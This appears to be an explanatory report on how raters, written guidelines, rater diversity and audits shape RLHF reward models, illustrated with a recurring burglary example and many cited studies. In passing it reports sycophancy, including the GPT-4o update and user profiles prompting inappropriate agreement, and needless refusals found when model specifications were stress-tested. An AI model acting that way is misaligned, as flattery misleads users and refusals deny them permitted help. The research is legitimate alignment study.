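The same model can also portray a crime differently for different users. Haq and Saldías included a prompt about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman. When the user claimed to be Black or Singaporean, the models mostly gave vague answers that mentioned "legal trouble" or the misuse of campaign funds. When the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the models were blunter and mentioned a conviction or time in prison.

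The researchers picked out this one example, so it can't show how often such changes occur. But the models' parameters were identical in every case. Anyone who saw only one version of the answer might mistake an effect of the prompt for a fixed habit that raters had taught the model.

#### From raters to readers

Raters could influence public views of crime through a model only if several things happened in turn. The evidence for each step comes mostly from topics other than crime.

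| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters see answers that explain crime differently | Models' answers to the same prompt often express similar values, so many pairs may not differ in this way |
| Raters prefer one explanation | Community Alignment's raters disfavoured social criticism, often in answers to practical requests |
| The reward model learns the preference | Experiments show this for formatting and for LMArena's votes against refusals |
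| Optimisation makes the explanation more common | Dierking and colleagues showed this for opposing sides of everyday dilemmas |
| Readers change their views | Experiments on crime metaphors disagree |

Raters may have pushed chatbots towards blaming individuals or towards blaming society for crime, but this evidence doesn't establish either. A developer could test the first four steps directly. Raters would choose between answers about burglary that match in figures, length and tone, where one attributes burglary to poverty and the other to too little policing. The developer would then train one model on those choices and another on the same choices reversed, and ask both about a different crime, such as car theft. If the two models gave different causes, the raters' choices would be the reason.

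## What a more diverse pool of raters can and cannot correct

If raters' choices taught a model to attribute burglary to the failings of burglars, the developer could recruit different raters. Whether that is the right remedy depends on what the developer wants raters for.

### When diversity is the right remedy

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

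- As extensions of the designer, raters apply the developer's own judgement to more answers than its staff could read.
- As evidence, they tell the developer something it doesn't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive.
- As authorities, they represent the public, and the developer accepts their decision even where it disagrees.

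A developer that wants its raters to act as extensions of itself should hire people who agree with it and has no reason to recruit a representative pool. Coyne says InstructGPT's raters had this role because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Their screening test also had a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with those researchers. For this role, it was not a defect that the 40 contractors didn't resemble the public, though one can object that OpenAI should have given them a different role.

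Raters who judge facts need expertise. To identify whom an answer might harm, Coyne argues for a wide range of raters, since outsiders often can't foresee how an answer would hurt someone in a different situation. A small group may then need more raters than its share of the population would give it. If the ratings are meant to show what a community thinks, the sample should be proportional to the community. The same applies when raters decide on everyone's behalf, because random, representative selection is their only claim to that authority.

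A single answer about burglary can raise several of these questions. Checking the figures takes expertise. Coyne would leave tone and style mostly to the company. The choice to dwell on victims or on offenders is closer to Coyne's example of political controversy, which Coyne thinks the public should decide. Coyne therefore recommends separate raters and instructions for separate qualities. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

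Giving raters authority also requires the developer to give up some control. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff can't claim to be following the public. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is.

### What diverse datasets found

PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples roughly matched to the British and American censuses. But all spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, and the order depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B seven places higher among Africans. Random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best, so some of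 the regional shifts may be chance.

The researchers then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. In the American sample, panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100 did. Panels of 100 white people chose models that were slightly better overall than the representative panels' choices, but worse for non-white people. A representative panel therefore doesn't always produce the highest average satisfaction, and the average can be high even when a minority is worse off.

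*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one set of 990 conversations, 173 raters in the United States and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. For another set of 350, 123 Americans, recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, each rated every conversation. The researchers excluded 19 of these 123 raters for careless work.

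Whether a majority calls a chatbot's reply unsafe can depend on who the raters are. In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. A majority of all 104 raters considered it unsafe, but an all-white pool would not have produced that majority.

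The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and the gap was not typical. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women's odds of rating a conversation unsafe were about half those of white men, while South Asian women's odds were higher than those of white raters of either sex. These estimates rest on few people, since the data include only 24 East Asian raters. The statistical model also explained about 60% of the variation with or without the combinations.

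A diverse pool is not necessarily stricter. In the set of 350 conversations, a safety expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34%, and most of these disagreements (30% of the set) were over conversations that the expert marked unsafe and the majority called safe. A developer who treats ratings as evidence about harm might want to act on a sizeable minority's warning, while one who treats raters as authorities would give more weight to the majority's view.

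#### Differences between individuals

Community Alignment has 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Half of them made at least 67 comparisons, enough to estimate individual tastes as well as group averages. Movva and colleagues did this for the English conversations by giving each rater a separate coefficient for each feature:

β_rater ~ Normal(β_average, τ²)

A positive coefficient means that the rater favours the feature, and τ measures how much raters differ. For paragraphs instead of lists, the average coefficient is −0.37 and τ is 0.42, the largest τ of any feature. In a bell curve with these values, slightly less than a fifth of raters fall above zero, close to the 18% who prefer paragraphs according to Movva and colleagues. For answers that emphasise sustainability, the average is −0.28 and τ is 0.22, which implies that about one rater in ten favours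 them.

Raters' preference between paragraphs and lists varied with age, gender and education, while their preference about sustainability varied with country and politics. A company could therefore balance its pool by country and still misjudge how many people want paragraphs. Movva and colleagues report that the differences between groups are statistically significant, but they don't report how large they are.

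People in the same group often disagree in other studies too. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Agreement about toxicity within the groups they compared ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a study of sexism in tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and demographics and random error accounted for the rest.

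#### From different raters to different models

Ali and colleagues also trained models on different groups' ratings, which is the most direct test of whether changing the raters changes the model. Everyone rated answers from the same set, and the compared groups contributed equal numbers of ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between white and Black raters' models was similar.

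Men, conservatives and Black raters had rated the original answers more favourably, so the direction of these effects may simply mean that their feedback gave the models less to correct. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so the results don't show which model each group would have liked best. They do show that the choice of raters has a small but measurable effect on the finished model.

### One score for two groups

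Suppose that two answers about burglary give the same figures, but one centres on victims and the other on offenders' circumstances. In an invented example, 45% of group A and 90% of group B prefer the victim-centred answer. If b is group B's share of the raters, the share of the whole pool that prefers it is

(1 − b) · 45% + b · 90%

| Group B's share of raters | Pool's preference for the victim-centred answer | Answer with the higher score |
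|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.3% | Offender-centred |
| 11.1% | 50% | Neither |
| 30% | 58.5% | Victim-centred |
| 50% | 67.5% | Victim-centred |

Adding members of group B reverses the result once they make up more than a ninth of the pool. Adding more beyond that point only widens the lead, and strong optimisation makes the size of the lead hard to see. With group B at 30%, an accurate reward model gives the victim-centred answer a lead of 0.34. At a β of 50, a base model that wrote both answers equally often would then write the victim-centred one virtually every time. With group B at 5%, it would write that answer only 0.4% of the time.

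Neither pool produces a model that serves both groups. The first change in the table that matters replaces a model that disappoints 90% of group B with one that disappoints 55% of group A. That may well be an improvement, and a developer that had overlooked group B would have good reason to make it. But changing the pool only changes which answer scores highest, because the reward model still gives each answer a single score.

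### Methods that keep disagreement

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews three aims for a model that should reflect disagreement. "Overton" pluralism presents the range of views people hold, so one answer would cover the views of both victims and offenders. Steerable pluralism follows a stated perspective, such as a victim's point of view when a user asks for it. Distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population favour it.

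The raters' choices in the example can't show whether an answer covering both sides would satisfy anyone, because nobody compared it with the other two answers. The results of the other approaches can be calculated, and the table shows how often people would get the answer they prefer if group B made up 30% of users.

| Approach | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the victim-centred answer | 45% | 90% | 58.5% |
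| Match the pool's proportions | 49% | 57% | 51% |
| Maximise the worse-off group's result | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each group its majority's answer | 55% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Give each person their own choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

#### Distributional rewards

A model that matches the pool's proportions gives the victim-centred answer 58.5% of the time, whoever is asking. This keeps both answers in use, but many people get the wrong one by chance. Reward models that output a range of scores, like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, can flag the disagreement, but the developer still needs a rule for what the model should do about it.

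A model can also match a population overall while misrepresenting every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, and a model reverses the two figures. Its average of 50% is right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but the smaller the group, the fewer people there are to estimate its views from.

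Keeping every rating can also help. Ali and colleagues combined their raters' scores in five ways before training and measured how much each method reduced toxicity. Keeping all ratings reduced it by 0.242 on their scale, averaging them by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but their result is better evidence for using every rating than for preserving disagreement. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping the individual ratings, even though it gives each answer a single rating, as a majority vote does. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model serves more groups.

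#### Protecting the worse-off group

Max-min methods choose the policy that gives the worst-off group the best possible result. Suppose the model in the example gives the victim-centred answer a fraction q of the time. Group A then gets its preferred answer at a rate of 0.55 − 0.10q, and group B at a rate of 0.10 + 0.80q. A max-min method would choose q = 0.5, because the lower of the two rates is highest where they are equal.

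This raises group A from 45% to 50% and lowers group B from 90% to 50%. A developer might accept that loss to group B if group A had been suffering a serious harm, but probably not over a matter of taste. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, since a badly served minority within group A would not affect the calculation. Coyne cites a less absolute version by Shyam Ramesh and colleagues, which gives priority in training to groups with a higher cumulative loss.

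#### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model to predict each rater's judgement separately. A developer then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. Coyne classes this as an authority model because choosing the jurors explicitly decides whose view counts. One drawback is that a toxic-comment classifier scores worse once its test properly includes the labels of people outside the majority. Gordon and colleagues argue that the lower score is more accurate, since no classifier can satisfy every user.

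In a 12-person jury with ten members of group A and two of group B, support for the victim-centred answer would be 52.5%. Replacing one member of group B with one of group A would reduce support to 48.75% and reverse the verdict. The method shows whose votes decide the outcome, but it can't determine who should have the deciding seat. When a jury returns a single verdict, that verdict also doesn't reflect the losing side's preference.

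#### Personalisation

Giving each group the answer its majority prefers works better overall than any single policy in the table, but 45% of group A still get an answer they don't want. Tailoring answers to individuals avoids this, if the model can learn what each person wants.

Movva and colleagues tested this on the most divisive feature in Community Alignment, whether an answer uses paragraphs or lists. They estimated an average preference from raters who had made few comparisons, then adjusted it for each of the other raters using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1% in AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was small but reliable, and came from adjusting a single feature. When only a few conversations were available, choosing ones in which the two answers differed strongly in format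 gave better results.

Movva and colleagues deliberately adjusted style and left political and moral features alone. If a model learned that a user prefers one explanation of crime, it might stop offering the others, creating an echo chamber. Movva and colleagues raised this risk but did not measure it. In related work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user made every model they tested more likely to agree inappropriately.

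Personalisation also changes the aim to giving each user the answer they prefer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting one user's preference doesn't show that a model represents the range of views in a population. If every user in the example got their preferred answer, both groups would be satisfied, but they might not see each other's answers.

Even so, a single model can match only a limited share of people's preferences. In PRISM's American sample, people chose the most popular model first only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance with four answers.

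### Limits on any voting rule

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, shows that no method of counting can remove all of these conflicts. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result in 1951. Suppose people rank three or more options, and a rule must turn any possible set of rankings into one group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

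- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Reward models break the second condition when they rank answers by Borda count, which is why a poor one-line reply could reverse the order of two better burglary answers. A simple majority vote on each pair meets all three conditions but may not produce a ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

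A related theorem, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, covers rules that pick one winner from three or more possible winners. Unless one person always decides, someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Both theorems still apply when the pool of raters is larger or more representative.

Both theorems concern rankings, so one way around them is to ask people how strongly they feel. PRISM's slider and the five-point scale used by Ali and colleagues record some of that strength. But adding up these ratings requires one person's 80 to mean the same as another's, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

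The conflict between groups A and B doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, which does not apply to a choice between two options. Majority rule works in that case but still leaves a minority disappointed. Coyne notes that people are more willing to accept majority rule when they can expect to win on other questions. A group that is outnumbered on every question has less reason to accept it. Changing how votes are counted also can't restore the views of dissenters whom the developer has already removed from the pool.

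### What diversity cannot reach

Some preferences are so widely shared that recruiting different raters barely changes the feedback. In Community Alignment, the average coefficient for direct, practical suggestions is 0.39, with a standard deviation across raters (τ) of 0.22, which implies that only about 4% of raters would prefer something else. Even if the groups that Movva and colleagues studied differed in how strongly they favoured such suggestions, most raters in every group could still favour them. If a shared preference leads raters to overlook an error or dismiss a useful warning, raters in a representative pool will make the same mistake.

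Even a diverse pool of raters can't express a preference for a quality that none of the candidate answers has. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models particular values using PRISM's original answers. The fine-tuned models beat the untrained one on the chosen value only about half the time, no better than chance, compared with about 70–90% of the time when the candidates were more diverse. Inconsistent human raters can't explain the poor result, because GPT-4o made the choices.

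Adding raters doesn't turn unstable answers into settled preferences. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise caused by mistakes, poor task design or unclear conversations. A gap between two groups' answers could come from different values or from different readings of the question.

Finally, new raters may not offset the base model's leanings. Reward models trained on identical preference pairs kept their base model's preference for "freedom" or "love". Dialect prejudice is harder still for new raters to correct, because even a rater who speaks the dialect sees only one defendant's verdict at a time.

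## What written guidelines can and cannot correct

Recruiting different raters does little to correct a preference that nearly everyone shares. If most people in every group pick whichever burglary answer sounds more certain, the developer can instead give raters written guidelines on how to judge certainty.

A guideline can list the criteria, rank them for cases where they conflict, and give examples of good and bad answers. For the burglary pair, it might list accuracy, clarity and brevity, put accuracy first, and include an example answer marked down for treating one year's rise as a trend. A strict ranking settles every conflict, but sometimes badly. If accuracy always comes before clarity, an answer with one slightly more precise figure beats a much clearer one.

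### From intuition to detailed rules

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic gave the HH-RLHF raters few instructions and largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The researchers thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are hard to write down as rules, and they hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But the crowd was small, with about 20 people having supplied roughly 80% of the data when Anthropic began choosing its regular raters. Anthropic judged them mainly on how well they wrote in their conversations with the model.

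Anthropic's researchers later agreed with the raters on only about 63% of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar projects. Light instructions may be one reason, but they can't explain all of the disagreement, because Anthropic also didn't screen raters for agreement, which OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

Anthropic did tell its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. Bai and colleagues presume that this is why their models became somewhat more honest. Yet the raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Anthropic hadn't expected them to check facts, and a rule about honesty has little effect on falsehoods that raters don't notice.

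The task itself also tended to make conversations in the harmlessness half become more harmful, because raters picked the more harmful answer and each conversation continued from the answer they picked. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

Collecting preference data now requires highly detailed instructions, according to Lambert. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, raters score an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 3, using a written description of each score, and must ignore safety and morality. A complete guide to breaking into a house would count as very helpful. Ignoring safety and morality keeps raters from mixing them with helpfulness in one label. But under the same instructions, any answer that lacks depth and detail scores 0. If a model trained on these scores wrote long answers, the cause might be that instruction rather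 than the raters' taste.

Guidelines can also exclude a criterion. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had six people compare answers to coding prompts on seven qualities, including clarity and tone, and told them that correctness was not the criterion. That makes sense in a study of how well answers suit a particular user, but a reward model trained on such choices would learn little about whether the code works.

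Some researchers still keep instructions light on purpose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes asking people which of two answers they would rather receive, without suggesting that a more personalised answer was better. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices that participants had first marked as only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when testing models. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a guideline could influence many choices. Naming a criterion could make the unstable choices more consistent, but it would also push them in whatever direction its author chose.

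### Project Lily

Outsiders rarely see the guides that companies give their raters. An exception is Project Lily, in which OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to improve ChatGPT's answers to real users. Cox, who reported on the project for 404 Media in September 2026, saw instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system.

A contractor first reads a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, then summarises what the user seems to want, and finally rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to one guide, an excellent answer reflects an understanding of the user's intent, helps accurately and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid describing itself as if it were human.

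The summary probably makes contractors think about the request before they react to an answer's style. But if they misread the request, the mistake will affect their rating of every answer to it. The word "appropriately" also leaves contractors to decide how much warmth an answer needs, which is the hardest part. Someone whose house was burgled last night may need more warmth than someone who wants ten years of figures.

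Warmth can conflict with the rule against sycophancy. If a user wrongly believes that burglary has doubled, the answer that feels warmest may be the one that agrees. A contractor who follows the rule would mark that answer down, but a user might click thumbs-up. OpenAI suspected that this kind of signal had contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. To find out how much the guidance changes the model, OpenAI would have to compare ratings from contractors who received it with ratings from contractors who did not.

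#### Raters who don't follow the rules

A guideline can't help if the rater ignores it. If a contractor pastes the guideline and the task into a chatbot, the result is effectively AI feedback. In a second report, on OpenAI projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors, Cox says some contractors check others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, telltale punctuation and suspicious speed. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable, and forbid telling a contractor what aroused suspicion. Mercor, a company that hires contractors for this work, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. One dismissed contractor admitted to having needed "a little boost".

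Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Deliberately picking the worst does twice as much damage as guessing. If 69% of honest raters choose the burglary list, someone who guesses chooses it 50% of the time, and someone who always reverses their honest choice chooses it 31% of the time. As the contractor suspected, one person among hundreds would barely affect the scores. A longer guide would not change that person's mind.

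### Experiments on changing raters' choices

The most careful tests of whether instruction changes choices used a simple computer game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules. A delivery van moves around a grid, and the player loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. The participants then compared pairs of short paths the van might take.

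RLHF needs a formula that links such choices to rewards, and the researchers considered two. Both use the sigmoid from the Bradley–Terry model, but they score the paths differently:

partial return = points earned on the path

regret = V(start) − (points earned on the path + V(end))

V is the most that the van could still earn from a given square. Suppose the van starts seven moves from its destination, where V is 43. On path A, the van moves three squares away from the destination and collects two coins, earning −1 and ending ten moves from the destination, where V is 40. On path B, it moves three squares straight towards the destination, earning −3 and ending where V is 46. Path A has the higher partial return, but its regret is 4, while path B's is 0, so a person who cares about good play should choose B.

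The researchers tried to bring people's choices closer to one formula or the other. The table gives the share of choices each formula predicted, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people the formula | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
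| Taught the formula, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The last row shows the effect, for partial return, of replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because most people were already judging the paths that way. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither of two reworded questions reliably had its intended effect, and one significantly shifted choices towards a formula it wasn't meant to promote.

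Harder rules may also tire people. Those who learned the regret formula before moving to the new game had more trouble focusing than those who learned partial return, and rated themselves worse at applying what they learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue is why the training didn't carry over. The same could happen to a rater with a long guide, though they didn't test that.

Teaching had large effects, but the groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each person's 50 or so choices as independent. The taught groups also answered a different question from the control group. People who had learned partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far", so the wording may account for part of the gain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most training of language models compares single answers, where the difference between these formulas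 largely disappears. The experiments therefore don't show how much a guideline would change people's choices between two answers about burglary.

### Correcting an error or replacing a preference

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. They could hold what people wanted roughly constant in the game because they had set the points themselves. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people who had learned partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned regret. Yet in both groups, about 75% of choices matched the rule they had learned. People will apply a rule they only partly accept, so their choices alone won't show whether they accept it.

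The algorithm did not always learn better rewards when people followed a formula more closely. It learned comparatively poor rewards from the group taught partial return, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in the formula itself. After the switch to a new game, teaching either formula led to better rewards.

A guideline that makes raters check burglary figures against a police table corrects an error, because the table's accuracy doesn't depend on what raters prefer. A guideline that favours paragraphs over lists may only replace the raters' taste with its author's. Many rules fall between these two. A rater who usually picks the flattering answer might, on reflection, endorse a rule against it, in which case the rule brings out a preference the rater already had. Companies could cheaply find out whether raters endorse a guideline by asking how often they agree with it, as Hatgis-Kessell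 and colleagues did.

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation. Companies use it to collect people's judgements but also to decide what a model may produce, and they instruct raters in advance on what counts as good behaviour. Telling people which answer to give would make a survey worthless, but moderators need to know the company's policy. It is a problem when a company moderates and then presents the result as what people prefer.

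Politics shows how easily that could happen. PRISM's raters, who had no guidelines, chose answers that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic about 43% of the time. Suppose that a company told its raters always to prefer such answers, and that a share g of them obeyed while the rest chose as before. The answers that declined would then win

(1 − g) · 43% + g · 100%

of comparisons. This passes 50% once g exceeds about 12%, so if one rater in eight obeyed, the reward model would learn the opposite of the raters' original preference.

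A rule requiring political neutrality may well be good policy, since many people would object to a chatbot that campaigned. But the neutrality would come from the company. Anthropic has made its own choice public by publishing political neutrality as one of Claude's traits. If the same rule appeared only in a confidential guide for raters, anyone studying the preference pairs would mistake it for the raters' own preference.

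### When principles conflict

Raters who follow every rule still have to use their judgement when two rules conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the discretion of judges, who also have to apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. Unlike judges, who usually give reasons and face appeals, raters record only their choice.

To measure this discretion, the researchers took 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. They applied them to the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged every principle separately and decided which answer fitted it better, or that neither did. There are three possible outcomes:

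- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

If one burglary answer were more accurate than the other, the principles would all support choosing it as long as it was equally kind, but they might conflict if it was likely to frighten the user.

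The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. Raters had to decide for themselves on more pairs than that, because the principles sometimes favored neither option. Adding principles would make such cases rarer but probably create more conflicts, and 21 principles already allow 210 two-way conflicts.

Even when there was a consensus among the principles, HH-RLHF's raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time, and PKU-SafeRLHF's raters did so 14.4% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters had never seen this list of principles, and Anthropic had told its raters to use their own intuitions. A consensus can also rest on GPT-4o's interpretation of just one of the 21 principles. Some of the choices were probably careless, but others may reflect a reasonable consideration that wasn't on the list.

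#### Which principles win

When two principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often the raters sided with each, then gave every principle a weight w so that

P(rater sides with principle c over principle d) = sigmoid(w_c − w_d)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to principles instead of answers. No principle won every time, but HH-RLHF's raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least weight to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one might expect since their task was to identify harm.

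Buyl and colleagues then worked out the same kind of ranking for various models. The table shows the share of pairs of principles that each model put in the opposite order from the raters. An unrelated ranking would reverse about 50% of the pairs.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama 3 | 14% | 16% |
| Reward model built on Mistral | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
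| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Llama 3 before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama 3 after RLHF | 71% | 52% |

The two reward models, trained on each dataset's choices, learned the raters' priorities fairly well. The language model trained with such reward models did not, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to pass on people's discretion. Their test can't quite establish this, because they had the language models judge pairs of answers, while RLHF had trained Llama 3 to write answers. The model might have learned to write what the raters wanted but remained a poor judge of other models' work. On HH-RLHF, it chose against a consensus about two thirds of the time both before and after training, which suggests it was a poor judge all along.

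### Guidelines applied by a model

With AI feedback, a developer can apply the same guideline to millions of answers without hiring more people. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's ratings, and at a low temperature the model rates the same answer much the same way each time. So AI feedback reduces the variation between raters, including variation that reflects real differences of opinion.

Raising the temperature adds a different kind of variation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1.2 to imitate the spread of human judgements, and reports that the resulting proportions closely followed people's. This helps predict an average, but 50 random draws from one model can't supply the view of someone whose experience the model lacks.

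#### The author's choices

The best-known form of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model critique and compare answers according to written principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model draws on only one principle for each comparison.

If the draw is random, the number of principles on a theme determines how much that theme counts. Suppose three principles favour the cautious burglary paragraph, one favours the direct list, and the rest favour neither. The paragraph wins three-quarters of the draws that favour either answer, and a reward model that learned this would score it 1.1 points higher. If the author merged the three cautious principles into one, the two answers would tie, although the document would mean the same.

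#### The judge's tastes

The model that applies the principles also has to interpret them. In the experiment by Buyl and colleagues, GPT-4o went against a consensus of the principles on fewer than 1% of pairs, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on HH-RLHF. But GPT-4o had also decided what the principles favoured, so its low rate doesn't show that it followed them best. A company that used one model both to apply its guideline and to check the results would probably get a similarly low rate. The model's biases, such as the preference for agreeable answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in AI judges, could then enter the training data unnoticed.

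AI judges seem to agree with people more often when the criterion is explicit. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), people and a model compared 30 pairs of texts. They agreed 63% of the time on which text followed its instructions better, but only 40% on which was better written. These figures are rough because only one person judged each pair and could call it a tie. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people's preferences matched a model's ranking of correctness in 41 of 57 comparisons, excluding 39 that people had called equal. AI judges would therefore probably match people's verdicts more often when applying a guideline on burglary figures than one on appropriate warmth.

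#### Published specifications

Some companies publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. It guides training and lets outsiders see some of the company's choices, but it has the same gaps as a guideline for people. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 12 leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios, each forcing a choice between two values. The models' answers revealed conflicting principles in the specifications, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to separate a good answer from a poor one.

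Where the models disagreed most, their answers violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the failures, which included needless refusals, appeared even among models trained on the same specification. A developer can use disagreement between models to find the passages of a specification that need rewriting, but still has to decide which value should take priority. Because the researchers generated the scenarios to force hard choices, their results don't show how often these gaps affect ordinary questions, such as one about burglary.

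## What audits can and cannot correct

Developers write guidelines before raters start work, so the guidelines only address problems that somebody foresaw. Auditors look for the remaining problems afterwards, in the raters, the preference pairs, the reward model or the finished model.

### Auditing the raters

Showing raters some pairs twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, can reveal whether they all share a weak preference or are split between two groups with fixed preferences. A reward model can't distinguish these cases. Suppose raters choose the burglary list over the paragraph 69% of the time. If they all share a weak preference, each rater has a 69% chance of choosing the list each time and will repeat a choice only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). If they are split into two groups with fixed preferences, every rater will make the same choice both times.

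Showing raters the same pair of responses with a different question tests the effect of task framing. If the same raters pick a response written as a list as "more helpful" and one written as a paragraph as "more accurate", the developer has to decide which question it meant to ask.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe a mistake in the prompt. The researchers did not test this, but a company could by having the prompt's author and an independent rater judge the same pairs of answers.

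None of these checks will expose a preference that every rater holds consistently. If all raters always pick the response with a list, they will look perfectly reliable when they are shown the same pair again. Auditors also often lack the records to look for other causes. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually omit what the rater had read earlier, the length of the shift and the timing of breaks.

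### Auditing the preference pairs

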